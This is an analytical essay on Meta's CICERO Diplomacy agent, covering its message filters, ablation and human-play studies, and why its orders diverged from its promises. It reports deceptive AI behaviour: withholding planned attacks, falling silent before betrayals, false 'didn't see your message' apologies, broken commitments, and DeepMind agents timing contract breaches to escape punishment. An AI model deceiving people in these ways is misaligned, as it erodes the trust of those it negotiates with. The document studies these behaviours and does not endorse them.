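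### Why messages could work only through the anchor

Meta could have trained a single network to predict CICERO's final score directly from a message. It would have learned which messages tend to appear in games that go well, and might have overrated friendly messages, much as the imitation agents did.

In the value filter, a message can affect the score only by changing the anchor policy, which can change what the planner predicts the recipient will do. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as assuming that messages affect outcomes only through beliefs. The planner also lowers the probability of actions that would hurt the recipient, so CICERO gains little in the calculation by asking for an obviously bad move or promising something too good to be true.

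They call this a partial solution, since the anchor can still misread a message. Suppose CICERO is playing Russia and one of its candidate messages is the false thank-you to England. In the earlier invented example, the move to Belgium keeps a probability of 50% even after planning, so the value filter could rate this message highly. The intent-correspondence filter might not reject it either, because the message is about England's orders, not Russia's.

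The filter also leaves out a message's effect on the relationship, because it is based only on what the recipient is likely to order this turn. It therefore treats a frank warning that loses CICERO a supply centre now as a mistake, even if the warning makes CICERO's promises more believable for the rest of the game.

Andrew Goff, the expert player on the CICERO team, thinks this kind of frankness helps. He told Vice that giving away attacks "didn't matter" and that CICERO performed better even when it openly said it was attacking. In his view, if a player admits to an attack, others will believe that player's later promises not to attack. If he is right, the value filter sometimes removed messages that would have helped CICERO in the long run. The experts' 62% preference does not show whether he is right, because they judged single messages and not the games that followed.

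### Saying nothing false and being open

When CICERO plans to cooperate, the two filters usually favour the same messages. If it is going to support an Italian move, telling Italy so makes CICERO's support order look more likely and makes Italy more likely to order the move, so both filters tend to let the message through.

The two filters favor different messages when the plan would hurt the recipient. In the Brest example, England would gain most from the false message about the North Sea. Its plan is worth 0.195 if France then defends Brest only 10% of the time. The intent-correspondence filter rejects that message because it contradicts the plan, and the value filter tends to reject the true announcement because it would spoil the attack. The remark about Italy passes both filters.

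France has then read nothing false, but it has not learned what it most needed to know. The intent-correspondence filter only stops CICERO from making its plan look less likely than before. It does not require CICERO to make the plan clearer, and the value filter favours keeping the plan from France. Together, the filters made CICERO more truthful about its current plan than a player who said whatever was most profitable, but CICERO could still withhold that plan.

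CICERO could also send nothing. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra recalls that when CICERO planned to betray a player, or to do something else the player would dislike, it would stop writing to them. He explains that the dialogue model produced honest candidate messages and the filter for strategic value then rejected all of them. The same thing sometimes happened when an ally turned down CICERO's proposal and suggested a plan that suited CICERO less.

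*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* (2022) already included a guess that CICERO fell silent when none of its candidates passed the filters. But the value filter that Bakhtin and colleagues describe removes only three of eight candidates, so it could not have caused this silence alone. The other filters may have rejected the remaining five, or Zijlstra may be describing a different version of the agent. CICERO's rules for starting conversations may also have contributed, because after the first two game years they favoured players it planned to cooperate with.

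Goff remembers CICERO as more forthcoming. He told Vice that it did not volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Both accounts can be true, since the value filter acted only some of the time, but neither man says how often CICERO stayed silent.

Goff also says that CICERO learned "on its own" not to volunteer information. Brown's lecture suggests otherwise, at least for planned attacks, because the team built the value filter to make CICERO say less about them.

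After such a silence, if CICERO was still working with the player it had just annoyed, it would often open the next turn with an apology, according to Zijlstra. It would write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. This was probably not part of the design. Zijlstra thinks CICERO picked it up from the training data, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless CICERO used it several times on the same player. The other player would often forgive what looked like an honest mistake and keep cooperating, while CICERO kept the better position it had gained.

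In the cases Zijlstra describes, the excuse was false. CICERO had processed the ally's message and kept to its own plan because that plan scored better. The intent-correspondence filter was not built to catch this, since it compares a message with the orders CICERO is about to give, not with CICERO's reasons for last turn's orders. There was also no reason for the value filter to reject the excuse if it made the other player more likely to cooperate.

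## Did talking, and planning around the talk, improve CICERO's play?

CICERO's average score of 25.8% in the league could have come from good tactics alone. To credit its conversations, researchers would have to show that talking changed CICERO's orders, that the new orders fitted better with what other players did, and that this raised its score. The league games give fairly direct evidence on the first two, but the evidence on scores comes from simulated games in which all the other players were also programs.

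### Orders from before and after the talking

A support for another player's move works only if that player orders the move, so these supports are a good measure of coordination. Brown and colleagues counted them in the 40 league games. They also generated orders for the same positions with CICERO at the start of each turn, before any messages, and with Diplodocus-High, a version of Meta's agent for games without negotiation. The table gives averages per game.

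| Source of the orders | Supports given to other players' units | Supports given to their moves | Coordinated support moves | Effective supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO's final orders | 6.875 | 4.075 | 2.600 | 1.475 |
| CICERO at the start of the turn | 5.775 | 3.550 | 2.075 | 1.100 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.375 | 3.625 | 1.575 | 0.975 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 3.514 | 1.721 |

A support move is coordinated when the other player actually orders the move it supports. If Italy supports an Austrian move from Vienna to Bohemia and the Austrian army stays in Vienna, the support is not coordinated. A support is effective when the turn would have ended differently if the supporting unit had held instead. Support for a move into an empty region that nobody else enters can be coordinated without being effective. The last two columns include supports that the player received as well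 as those it gave, so dividing them by the earlier columns does not give a success rate.

Over 40 games, CICERO's final orders contained 275 supports for other players' units, 44 more than its orders from the start of each turn. Some orders would have changed even without messages, because CICERO drew its candidate actions at random. But random changes are unlikely to coordinate CICERO's orders with other players', and the number of coordinated supports rose by a quarter, from 83 to 104. That increase closed a little over a third of the gap between CICERO's starting orders and the human average. Effective supports rose from 44 to 59, or about three more in every eight games.

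CICERO played only its final orders. To fill in the other two agent rows, Brown and colleagues had to pair orders that were never played with the orders people gave after negotiating. Suppose Italy agrees during the turn to support Austria into Bohemia, but CICERO's starting orders would have sent the Austrian army to Galicia. The comparison counts Italy's support as wasted, though without the conversation Italy would probably have used its army for something else. The comparison therefore measures how well CICERO adjusted to what people had told it, not how the games would have gone if CICERO had never spoken.

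CICERO had also been talking since the first turn, which could affect its starting orders. Its position on the board partly resulted from earlier agreements, and its models could still take some earlier messages as input. In a game without any talk, CICERO might have coordinated even less than its starting orders suggest.

The gap between CICERO and Diplodocus-High is larger, but the two agents also differ in their value functions and in how closely they keep to human play. Diplodocus-High gave the most supports but had the fewest effective ones. It could only guess other players' planned moves from the board.

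Human players coordinated the most, yet their average score was less than half of CICERO's. Players can win in ways other than coordinating, so extra coordination does not prove that talking raised CICERO's score.

### Removing parts of CICERO

Brown and colleagues measured how removing parts of CICERO affected its scores by having each modified version play against six identical opponents. Each pairing of a modified version with a type of opponent had 280 games, 40 with the modified version playing each of the seven countries. The opponents were either imitation agents, which chose their moves and intents as a highly rated human would, or complete copies of CICERO. Games with six complete copies took much more computation, so Meta ran fewer of those pairings.

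| Agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | – |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% ± 1.2 | – |
| Sends no messages and plans without them | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
| Value function from human games only | 25.8% ± 1.5 | 8.2% ± 0.8 |
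| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
| Sends more messages, without intents or filters | 52.0% ± 1.9 | – |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent that sends no messages | 1.1% ± 0.3 | – |
| Imitation agent that sends more messages | 23.6% ± 1.6 | 4.8% ± 0.5 |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% ± 1.0 | – |

An agent playing six copies of itself must average an even share of 14.3%. The ± figures appear to be standard errors, and a dash marks a pairing without a published result.

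Against imitation agents, CICERO's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it received messages but sent none, and to 10.8% when its planning also ignored the messages it received. The 10.8% score is about the same as Diplodocus-High's. Taken at face value, the difference between 32.0% and 10.8% means that conversation tripled CICERO's score.

The version without intents or filters makes that reading doubtful. Its messages matched its plan less closely and made sense less often, but it scored 35.5%, 3.5 points more than the full agent. That difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the worse messages hurt its play. Removing the nonsense filters alone had almost the same effect.

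Brown and colleagues attribute these results to the number of messages. An agent without filters sends more messages, and against imitation agents, scores correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages, whatever they said. The imitation agents had learned to treat frequent messages as a sign of friendship. Even an imitation agent, which does no planning, scored 1.1% when silent, 14.3% with the usual number of messages and 23.6% with more. Games against such opponents cannot show how much intents help, because the effect of sending more messages hides any benefit from sending better ones.

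The same rows do show a benefit from planning. CICERO scored about 13 points more than the imitation agent when both were silent, 18 more when both sent the usual number of messages, and 27 more when both sent many. Planning helped CICERO more as its opponents became friendlier.

Copies of CICERO are better opponents for this test, since sending four times as many messages to them made little difference. Against them, the agent that neither sent messages nor used them in planning scored 10.5%, about a quarter less than an even share. The drop is almost four standard errors, so conversation helped in these games. The value function probably mattered more, since the version that learned its value function only from human games scored 8.2%.

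Removing intents and filters had no detectable effect on play against CICEROs. The score was 14.5%, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a gain or loss of about two points.

These experiments provide little evidence about either link on its own. Meta tested the link from messages to the anchor policy only in an agent that sent no messages. Planning without the other players' messages lowered that agent's score by 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the benefit is uncertain. Brown and colleagues don't report testing an agent that talked normally but ignored the conversation when it planned, which would have been a more direct test. To test the link from intents to messages, they removed the intents and the filters together, so if intents helped and filtering hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

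The league also differed in that CICERO used the more talkative setting, so the agent that people played against was closer to the one that scored 50.4% than to the one that scored 32.0%. At that higher message rate, removing intents and filters again made no clear difference.

### Real messages or random ones

In a 2024 experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether the content of CICERO's messages mattered. They ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen players could send messages and the other four were silent. The three talkers communicated in one of these ways, with 60 games for each:

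- They used ordinary language, as CICERO normally does.
- They sent only messages about moves and other game actions that a program could translate into a formal notation.
- They sent random messages from old human games, matched by year, sender's country and recipient's country.

Players had ten minutes to talk each turn, and the games stopped after 14 movement turns. Because some countries are easier to play than others, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the messages on the final number of supply centres from the effect of the country. They used Russia as the average for comparison.

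Messages about moves helped most, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither kind of meaningful message was significantly better than random text. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO's results are due to tactics, not communication.

The 14-to-1 ratio between the two effects is less precise than it looks. The data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be a considerable advantage, since 34 centres split among seven players average fewer than five each. France's advantage also reflects a difference in starting positions, so it does not show how much a player in a given position can gain by talking.

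The design had a fair chance of detecting a large effect. If meaningful messages had helped the three talkers cooperate, they could have taken centres from the four silent players. But in some games the talkers would have been far apart, like England and Turkey, with few chances to support each other early on.

This result does not contradict the drop to 10.5% that Brown and colleagues found, because the comparison here was with random messages, while their weakened agent sent none and ignored all those it received. Both results make sense if CICERO gains something from being in conversation but not much from the content of the messages. That would be odd for an agent whose messages are mostly about moves, and both experiments are uncertain enough that the content could still provide a modest benefit.

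Press coverage of the experiment went further. The 180 games included no people, but Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, describes the experiment right after the team's games against people and reports that limiting CICERO's communication did not significantly affect its high score. A reader could easily think this means its score against people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, also told Lee that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". In the league, however, CICERO's orders matched other players' orders more often after it had talked to them, which is evidence against a strong version of May's claim.

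May is only partly right that CICERO was strong because it had learned from many games which moves to make. Its tactical strength also depended heavily on self-play.

### Why copies are poor stand-ins for people

Self-play could underestimate the value of conversation, because two copies of CICERO may have less need to talk than two people. The copies use the same planner and value function, so each can predict the other fairly well without messages. If a joint attack would clearly help both, they may order it without discussing it. People plan differently from CICERO and from one another, and often have to ask what the others intend to do.

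Copies of CICERO may also react less to bad messages than people do. CICERO kept no separate record of who had misled it or written nonsense, whereas a real player can decide to stop working with someone for the rest of the game. If trust hardly matters in a test against copies, the test leaves out much of what intents and filters are for.

Games with people could settle the question, but Meta did not test silent agents or agents without intents in such games. Emily Dinan, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, warned that both kinds could frustrate players.

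Diplodocus's results don't establish how well a silent agent would have done in CICERO's league. Diplodocus scored about as well against people in games without talk as CICERO did in the league, but none of its opponents could negotiate either. A silent agent in the league would have faced six people who could make agreements with one another, perhaps against the one player who never answered.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to run five to ten games in which people would face a CICERO limited to messages about moves, and to compare the results with their 24 games against people, 20 of which a CICERO had won. Several CICEROs played in each of those 24 games, taking 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Ten more games would be too few to detect anything but a large effect. If the limit reduced the chance of a CICERO winning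 a game from 83% to 60%, CICEROs would still win at least eight games out of ten about one time in six.

There is some evidence that CICERO's advice helps people. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) adapted CICERO to advise human players on moves and messages. In a dozen games, both novices and experienced players benefited from some of the advice. It helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them, and players could benefit from reading the advice even if they didn't follow it. Gu and colleagues varied the kind of advice they gave, which could in principle separate the value of CICERO's moves from that of its messages, but a dozen games are very few for this.

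### What people's messages predict

Li and colleagues also examined whether the content of talk matters, using their labels for eight negotiation tactics in 4,000 recorded human games from webDiplomacy. Discussing moves was the tactic most closely linked to yearly gains in supply centres, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those gains. All eight tactics correlated positively with gains, as one would expect if successful players simply wrote more.

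Li and colleagues therefore ran a regression that controlled for the length of the messages. Discussing moves still had the strongest positive association with gains, followed by building rapport. Apologies and compliments had almost no association with gains, while reasoning, reassurance and sharing information about other players now had a negative one. These negative results do not show that explaining a move or reassuring an ally is a mistake, because players who wrote a lot used more of every tactic, which makes the effects of the tactics hard to separate. Still, the differences between tactics suggest that what players write helps predict their success, beyond how much they write.

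Statistical models given the tactics and the length of the messages predicted only weakly whether a player would gain centres. They were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the more common answer. A fairer comparison would be with a model given the position on the board, since a player about to capture a centre has a good reason to discuss moves.

Li and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by comparing eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. Among players with five centres, winners used the eight tactics about 20 times a year and losers about 12.5 times. With six centres, the figures were about 18 and 11. The differences were also statistically significant at four, seven and eight centres, but not at three or above eight. Even with equal numbers of centres, winners may have talked more because they already had better allies.

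Discussing moves was the best of the eight predictors, which is the most relevant result for CICERO because its intents controlled moves. This gives some support to Meta's decision to build intents from moves. But the evidence comes from people, who choose their words and moves together, so it cannot show how much worse an agent with CICERO's tactics would play if its messages stopped following its plan.

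Li and colleagues also trained language models on 18,420 messages from turns in which people gained centres. The models' mix of tactics became more like people's, but the models did not play complete games, so it is unknown whether copying these tactics would help a program win.

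## Why could CICERO's orders differ from what it had said?

CICERO could send a message that matched its plan and then give different orders a few minutes later. It could also send a message that no plan supported. The table lists six causes and separates what Meta's researchers have documented from what the design implies.

| Cause | Documented | Inferred from the design |
|---|---|---|
| A later message changed the plan | CICERO sometimes dropped moves it had discussed | The player it had promised often got no warning |
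| Breaking a promise had no price | CICERO had no model of long-term relationships | A small gain could outweigh an ally's trust |
| Imitation chose the moves for later turns | The planner did not evaluate those moves | Promises about the next turn were less reliable |
| The dialogue model made mistakes | Some messages contradicted the plan or earlier messages | The filter for contradictions could not catch some of them |
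| Intents covered only moves | They could not control explanations or questions | Offers of a lasting alliance had no plan behind them |
| A separate machine wrote to each player | Messages could be slightly out of date | Two machines could be working from different plans |

### A promise that was true when CICERO sent it

Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and has an army in Serbia. Turkey has armies in Greece and Bulgaria, Italy has a fleet in the Ionian Sea, and the turn lasts five minutes.

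| Time left | Event | CICERO's plan for the army in Serbia |
|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | CICERO tells Italy it will support the Italian fleet's move to Greece | Support Italy |
| 4:00 | Italy replies that it will make the move | Support Italy |
| 1:30 | Turkey offers to leave Bulgaria if CICERO moves there instead of helping Italy | Move to Bulgaria |
| 1:00 | CICERO tells Turkey it will move to Bulgaria | Move to Bulgaria |
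| 0:00 | Turkey leaves Bulgaria, CICERO takes it, and Italy attacks Greece alone and fails | – |

All four messages are true when the players send them, but CICERO still breaks its promise to support Italy. Before Turkey writes, CICERO expects the Turkish army to stay in Bulgaria and block a move there. Supporting Italy might then have an expected score of 0.20, against 0.17 for the move. After Turkey's offer, Bulgaria is likely to be empty, which raises the move's expected score to 0.23. The anchor policy may still favour the support, but its weight in CICERO's final choice is too small to outweigh the move's 0.03 advantage.

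Meta's researchers said CICERO's orders could differ from its messages because it sometimes changed its plan after sending them. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes a tweet in which Mike Lewis wrote that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. In the Reddit session, a researcher posting as MetaAI_Official gave the same reason why CICERO did not always do what it had discussed. Andrew Goff added that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them. None of them said how often this happened.

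Italy receives no warning in the example, and CICERO's message scheduler made one unlikely. Brown and colleagues explain that the scheduler did not receive CICERO's intents, so a change of plan could not prompt a message. It also did not reconsider whether to write to one player when a message arrived from another. Turkey's offer therefore leads CICERO to withdraw its support for Italy without giving it a new reason to write to Italy. If Italy wrote again, CICERO would base its reply on the new plan, but the value filter might favour a reply that did not mention Bulgaria.

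The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that people who really change their minds usually behave differently from CICERO. In its example, two people agree to share a flat, and then one gets a job in another town. If that person says so immediately, the other can make new arrangements. The comparison is a little unfair, since Diplomacy players compete with each other and often have good reason to keep quiet, but it does identify a gap in CICERO's design, which had no rule about when or how to announce a change.

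Forcing CICERO to keep every promise about the current turn would remove this cause, but CICERO could then no longer act on what it learned later in the turn. If Russia revealed that it was about to attack Budapest, the army in Serbia could not go back to defend it. Requiring CICERO only to warn the other player when its plan changed would be less restrictive, but the warning would give Italy time to turn against Austria. The rule would also fail when the plan changed in the last few seconds, because CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message.

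### What a broken promise cost

CICERO gains 0.03 by going to Bulgaria. If Italy's help over the rest of the game is worth 0.15 to CICERO, and the broken promise makes Italy 30 percentage points less likely to give it, the expected loss is 0.045. Keeping the promise would then have been the better choice for CICERO, even judged only by its own score.

CICERO's planner left this loss out because the value function gave the same estimate for the new position whether or not CICERO had promised Italy support. The recent orders would not have revealed the broken promise, since they showed CICERO capturing Bulgaria, not attacking Italy. Self-play could not have trained the value function to account for the harm from breaking a promise, because nobody made promises in those games.

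Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the game. Meta AI, by contrast, says in its announcement that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and devise a strategy to win that person's favour. Nothing in the published design makes such a plan, though the value function could rate a position highly because a neighbour was likely to cooperate, and the dialogue model could write friendly messages because people do. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe CICERO's communication as more transactional than the alliance building of top human players, which fits an agent that planned its messages one turn at a time.

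Adding conversations to self-play might have let the value function learn how valuable trust is. But it would have required more computation and risked producing messages that people could not understand. In earlier research, agents that practised talking to each other did well at their task but developed language that people could not interpret.

A fixed penalty for each broken promise would be simpler. In the example, a penalty of 0.03 would be enough to make CICERO support Italy. But a program would first have to recognise promises in ordinary messages, where players often leave out the unit or the place. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because too small a penalty would change little and too large a one would let an opponent obtain a promise early in the turn and then exploit it.

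### DeepMind's contracts and punishments

Two weeks after Meta announced CICERO, researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind published a different approach to the same problem. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that agreed on contracts instead of using ordinary language. A contract specified the actions each of two players could take on the next turn. Under a peace contract, neither player could attack the other's units or enter the other's supply centres. A second type of contract fixed both players' complete actions.

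A contract lists the allowed actions, so an agent can check its partner's orders against the list to see whether the partner has broken the agreement. CICERO's agreements existed only as text in the conversation, so it had no such list for checking whether it or anyone else had kept a promise.

When the contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break them. One type, the Conditional Deviator, looked for its best action on the assumption that its partners would keep their contracts, and broke its own contract if that action required it. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

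Like the Conditional Deviator, CICERO chose a strong reply to the moves it expected from the other players, but it did not assume that they would keep their word.

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences:

- Binary Negotiators made no more contracts with a player who had broken one with them.
- Sanctioning Agents tried to make that player lose. For the rest of the game, they chose actions to maximise Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning and Vⱼ is the contract breaker's. The researchers set α to 1, which gives the two equal weight.

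Refusing further contracts reduced the advantage of breaking them, and sanctions reduced it more. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

The researchers then tuned a Learned Deviator to choose the best time to break a contract when playing against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. With peace contracts, its first breach came at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents, or 1.0% with the other type of contract.

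The Learned Deviator kept its contracts because breaking them early led to punishment in the games used to tune it, not because anyone had given it a preference for honesty. CICERO's self-play contained no comparable punishment, and CICERO was not built to punish others either. Noam Brown, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO always tried to maximise its own score, so it would not normally give up points just to make a promise-breaker lose.

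A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to punish a player who breaks a contract. It gives up more when many players break contracts, which gives it a reason to stop punishing them. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to stable. Two of the researchers suggest in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) that cooperation may also need repeated games or a reputation system. CICERO's league hid usernames during play, which would have made it hard for players to carry a reputation from one game to the next.

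The contracts covered only the next turn's moves, so they would not have helped with promises that extended beyond it. The results show that punishment can leave an agent worse off for breaking an agreement with other agents like these. Because all the players were programs, the results don't show how people would respond to an agent that kept punishing them for the rest of the game.

### Promises about the next turn and beyond

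The moves CICERO promised for the next turn came from the imitation intent model, not the planner. When that turn began, the planner started again from the new board, with no stored commitment to follow.

One of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples of successful coordination shows that CICERO could promise help well before it had planned the moves involved. CICERO is playing Austria in 1901 when Italy asks about its long-term thinking. CICERO recommends a "lepanto", an Italian attack on Turkey by sea. Italy agrees but says it will need CICERO's help in 1902, which CICERO says it is happy to give.

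An intent in 1901 could include orders no later than spring 1902, so CICERO had no plan for autumn 1902. Bakhtin and colleagues present the exchange as CICERO building an alliance through a longer-term strategy, but they do not say whether CICERO gave the promised help.

The design implies that CICERO's promises about later turns were less reliable than its promises about the current turn, which at least began as the planner's choice. A promise for next spring might describe a move that the planner would have rejected, and the intent-correspondence filter checked only the current turn.

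To remove this cause, the planner would have had to evaluate the next turn before CICERO wrote about it. The current turn could lead to many possible boards, and repeating the full search for only ten of them would have taken about ten times as long, which was impractical in a five-minute turn. The result would still have been a forecast, since CICERO could change its plan once it knew the real board. Meta could instead have stopped CICERO from discussing later turns, but then CICERO could not have answered Italy's question.

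### The Venice exchange

CICERO sometimes contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues give an example in which CICERO plays Austria and one of the paper's authors plays Italy. CICERO asks whether Italy can move one unit from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy says that is the plan.

Later, CICERO writes that it is "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asks whether Italy will hold there. Italy protests that CICERO suggested the move, then offers support into the Aegean Sea and says it will hold in Venice. CICERO accepts the support and says everything is fine, without explaining the change.

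Brown and colleagues present this as a mistake that their filters missed. The dialogue model may have departed from its intent, or the intent may have changed between the messages. The example does not include the intents, so it does not show which happened. In either case, the intent-correspondence filter probably could not have caught the contradiction, because it checked only CICERO's own action and these messages were about Italy's moves.

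The dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that didn't match its intent, and the filter missed some of them. A promise in such a message can be false when it is sent, even if the plan never changes.

A stricter filter would catch more of these messages, but it would also reject more good ones. A program could instead turn the planned orders into fixed sentences. Those sentences would always match the plan, but CICERO could not hold a normal conversation, and people would probably soon recognise it as a machine.

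### Talk with no plan behind it

Players also make promises that do not name a move. If CICERO tells Turkey that they should work together for the whole game, the message fits any intent in which neither attacks the other in the next turn or two. CICERO could attack Turkey a year later without contradicting the intent behind its message, although Turkey would reasonably consider the alliance broken.

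Meta's examples encouraged offers like this. In one of the opening messages that expert players wrote for the dialogue model to imitate, Austria proposes an alliance with Turkey for the whole game and offers to try to get Turkey either Rumania or Sevastopol that year. An intent in the spring of 1901 ended with the orders for that autumn, so it could not contain an alliance for the whole game.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that explanations and questions had the same problem. The intent also left out third players, so a warning about what Germany would do did not have to match the planner's prediction for Germany.

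The dialogue model also invented details about a personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. People often discussed these things in the recorded games, but CICERO had no information about them. Meta's researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". This list rejected ten drafts in a sample of 1,330, but it could not catch invented details that used other words.

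Jonathan May, who worked on the 2024 experiments with CICERO, has a harsher view. He told Lee that its messages in general were "things a Diplomacy player has said before" and did not reflect what CICERO was doing. That fairly describes much of the talk that intents did not cover, but it is too strong for messages about current moves, since most of the messages that experts rated fit the plan.

Richer intents could have covered alliances and explanations, but Meta rejected them because they were harder to label and plan. CICERO could also have sent only messages about moves. That restriction did no measurable harm in Wongkamjan and colleagues' simulated games, but people may be less willing than copies of CICERO to work with a player who never discusses an alliance or gives a reason.

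### Seven machines in a five-minute turn

In the blitz league, a separate machine handled the conversation with each of the other six players, and a seventh updated CICERO's orders. Brown and colleagues write that the first six operated "wholly independently". A message could be slightly out of date when CICERO sent it, since only the recipient could interrupt it.

In the earlier example, suppose Italy asks for confirmation with 1:40 left. The machine handling Italy starts writing a reply based on the plan to support the move to Greece. Turkey's offer arrives ten seconds later, and the seventh machine changes the orders. The machine handling Italy still finishes its reply and, with 1:15 left, sends Italy a message that the support is coming. This time the promise is already false when CICERO sends it, so Goff's account, in which messages matched the plan when sent and the plan changed later,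 does not cover every case.

The machines could probably choose different actions even without a new message. CICERO drew many of its candidate actions at random, and it also randomly drew the combinations of other players' moves that it tested them against. If each machine did this separately, two of them could choose different actions when the expected scores were close. CICERO might then tell Italy and Turkey different things in the same minute. Brown and colleagues do not report how often the machines chose different actions.

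If every new message had interrupted all the machines, the plans would have been more up to date, but CICERO might have had no time to answer. It received about 160 messages per game over 16 negotiation turns, or about one every 30 seconds.

A less demanding change would be to compare each finished message with the latest orders just before sending it. CICERO would have to discard and rewrite some messages, which could leave a player without an answer near the deadline. Longer turns would allow time for the check and a new draft, but would also give the other players more time to send messages that changed the plan.

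## How often did CICERO break its word, and did it lie?

Comparing a game's messages with its orders shows how often players said one thing and did another. Identifying which of those cases were lies also requires knowing what the player planned when it sent the message, which a transcript does not record.

### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in their 24 games between people and CICERO. They recruited players on Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league. These players knew from the start that they were facing a machine, and the researchers asked them to guess which opponents were human.

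The players also gave information that ordinary games do not record. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the orders they were planning. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. In all, people sent 7,395 messages and the CICEROs sent 20,270.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then used a program to compare the messages with the orders:

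1. A language model, trained on hand-labelled Diplomacy messages, translates each message into a formal notation for its meaning.
2. The program picks out any action the sender says it will take. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as promising the proposed action.
3. It looks for that action among the sender's final orders. If the action is missing, the program counts a broken commitment.

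The results depended on who was writing to whom.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke their word to one another about twice as often as CICERO broke its word to them. The difference is 2.8 standard errors if every message is treated as independent. This assumption overstates the certainty, because one unreliable player can account for several broken commitments.

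Counting per message also favours a talkative player. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, and people sent about 107. Per seat, CICERO broke 1.3 commitments a game and people broke 1.4, so CICERO broke fewer commitments per message but about as many per game. Neither figure gives the share of promises that CICERO kept, since that would require counting the kept promises too.

The program made many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The program had caught 20 of these (recall 0.71) and wrongly flagged 19 other messages (precision 0.51). In one false alarm, Italy said it would retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack forced it out. The program treated this as a promise to move to Serbia, where Italy's unit already was.

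These errors could change the comparison in either direction. If the program raised false alarms on about 0.4% of messages regardless of sender, correcting for those and for the cases it missed would give about 0.5% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to one another, a ratio of about three to one. If most false alarms came from human messages, the gap would shrink. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report the errors separately for each kind of sender.

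The program can check only promises about moves. In one game, a human Italy agreed to an alliance with a CICERO playing Turkey and then betrayed it. The program did not detect the betrayal because the agreement named no move. It also looks back only one message. When France and Germany agreed over a long conversation to keep their armies away from their border, it missed Germany's move into Ruhr.

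Omissions do not count as broken commitments either. For example, CICERO broke no commitment if it talked to France about Italy while planning to attack France. This matters for CICERO in particular because its value filter favoured messages that hid such plans. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top human players also deceive others without saying anything untrue.

### What the players believed

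The human players thought CICERO lied about twice as often as other humans did. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies (1,005 messages), compared with 7.1% of the messages from other humans (162 messages).

Some of this distrust may have come from knowing that CICERO was a machine. Players could often tell which opponents were CICERO. Their guesses had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. CICERO's contradictions may also have looked like lies. In a survey with 42 responses, about 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and about 17% said the same of the AI players.

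Players were poor at spotting lies, though. People marked 45 of their messages to other humans as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about five. Picking 162 at random would have found about three. The 14.4% figure is therefore better evidence of how little people trusted CICERO than of how often it deceived them.

People also lied to CICERO more often than to one another. They marked 273 (5.3%) of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

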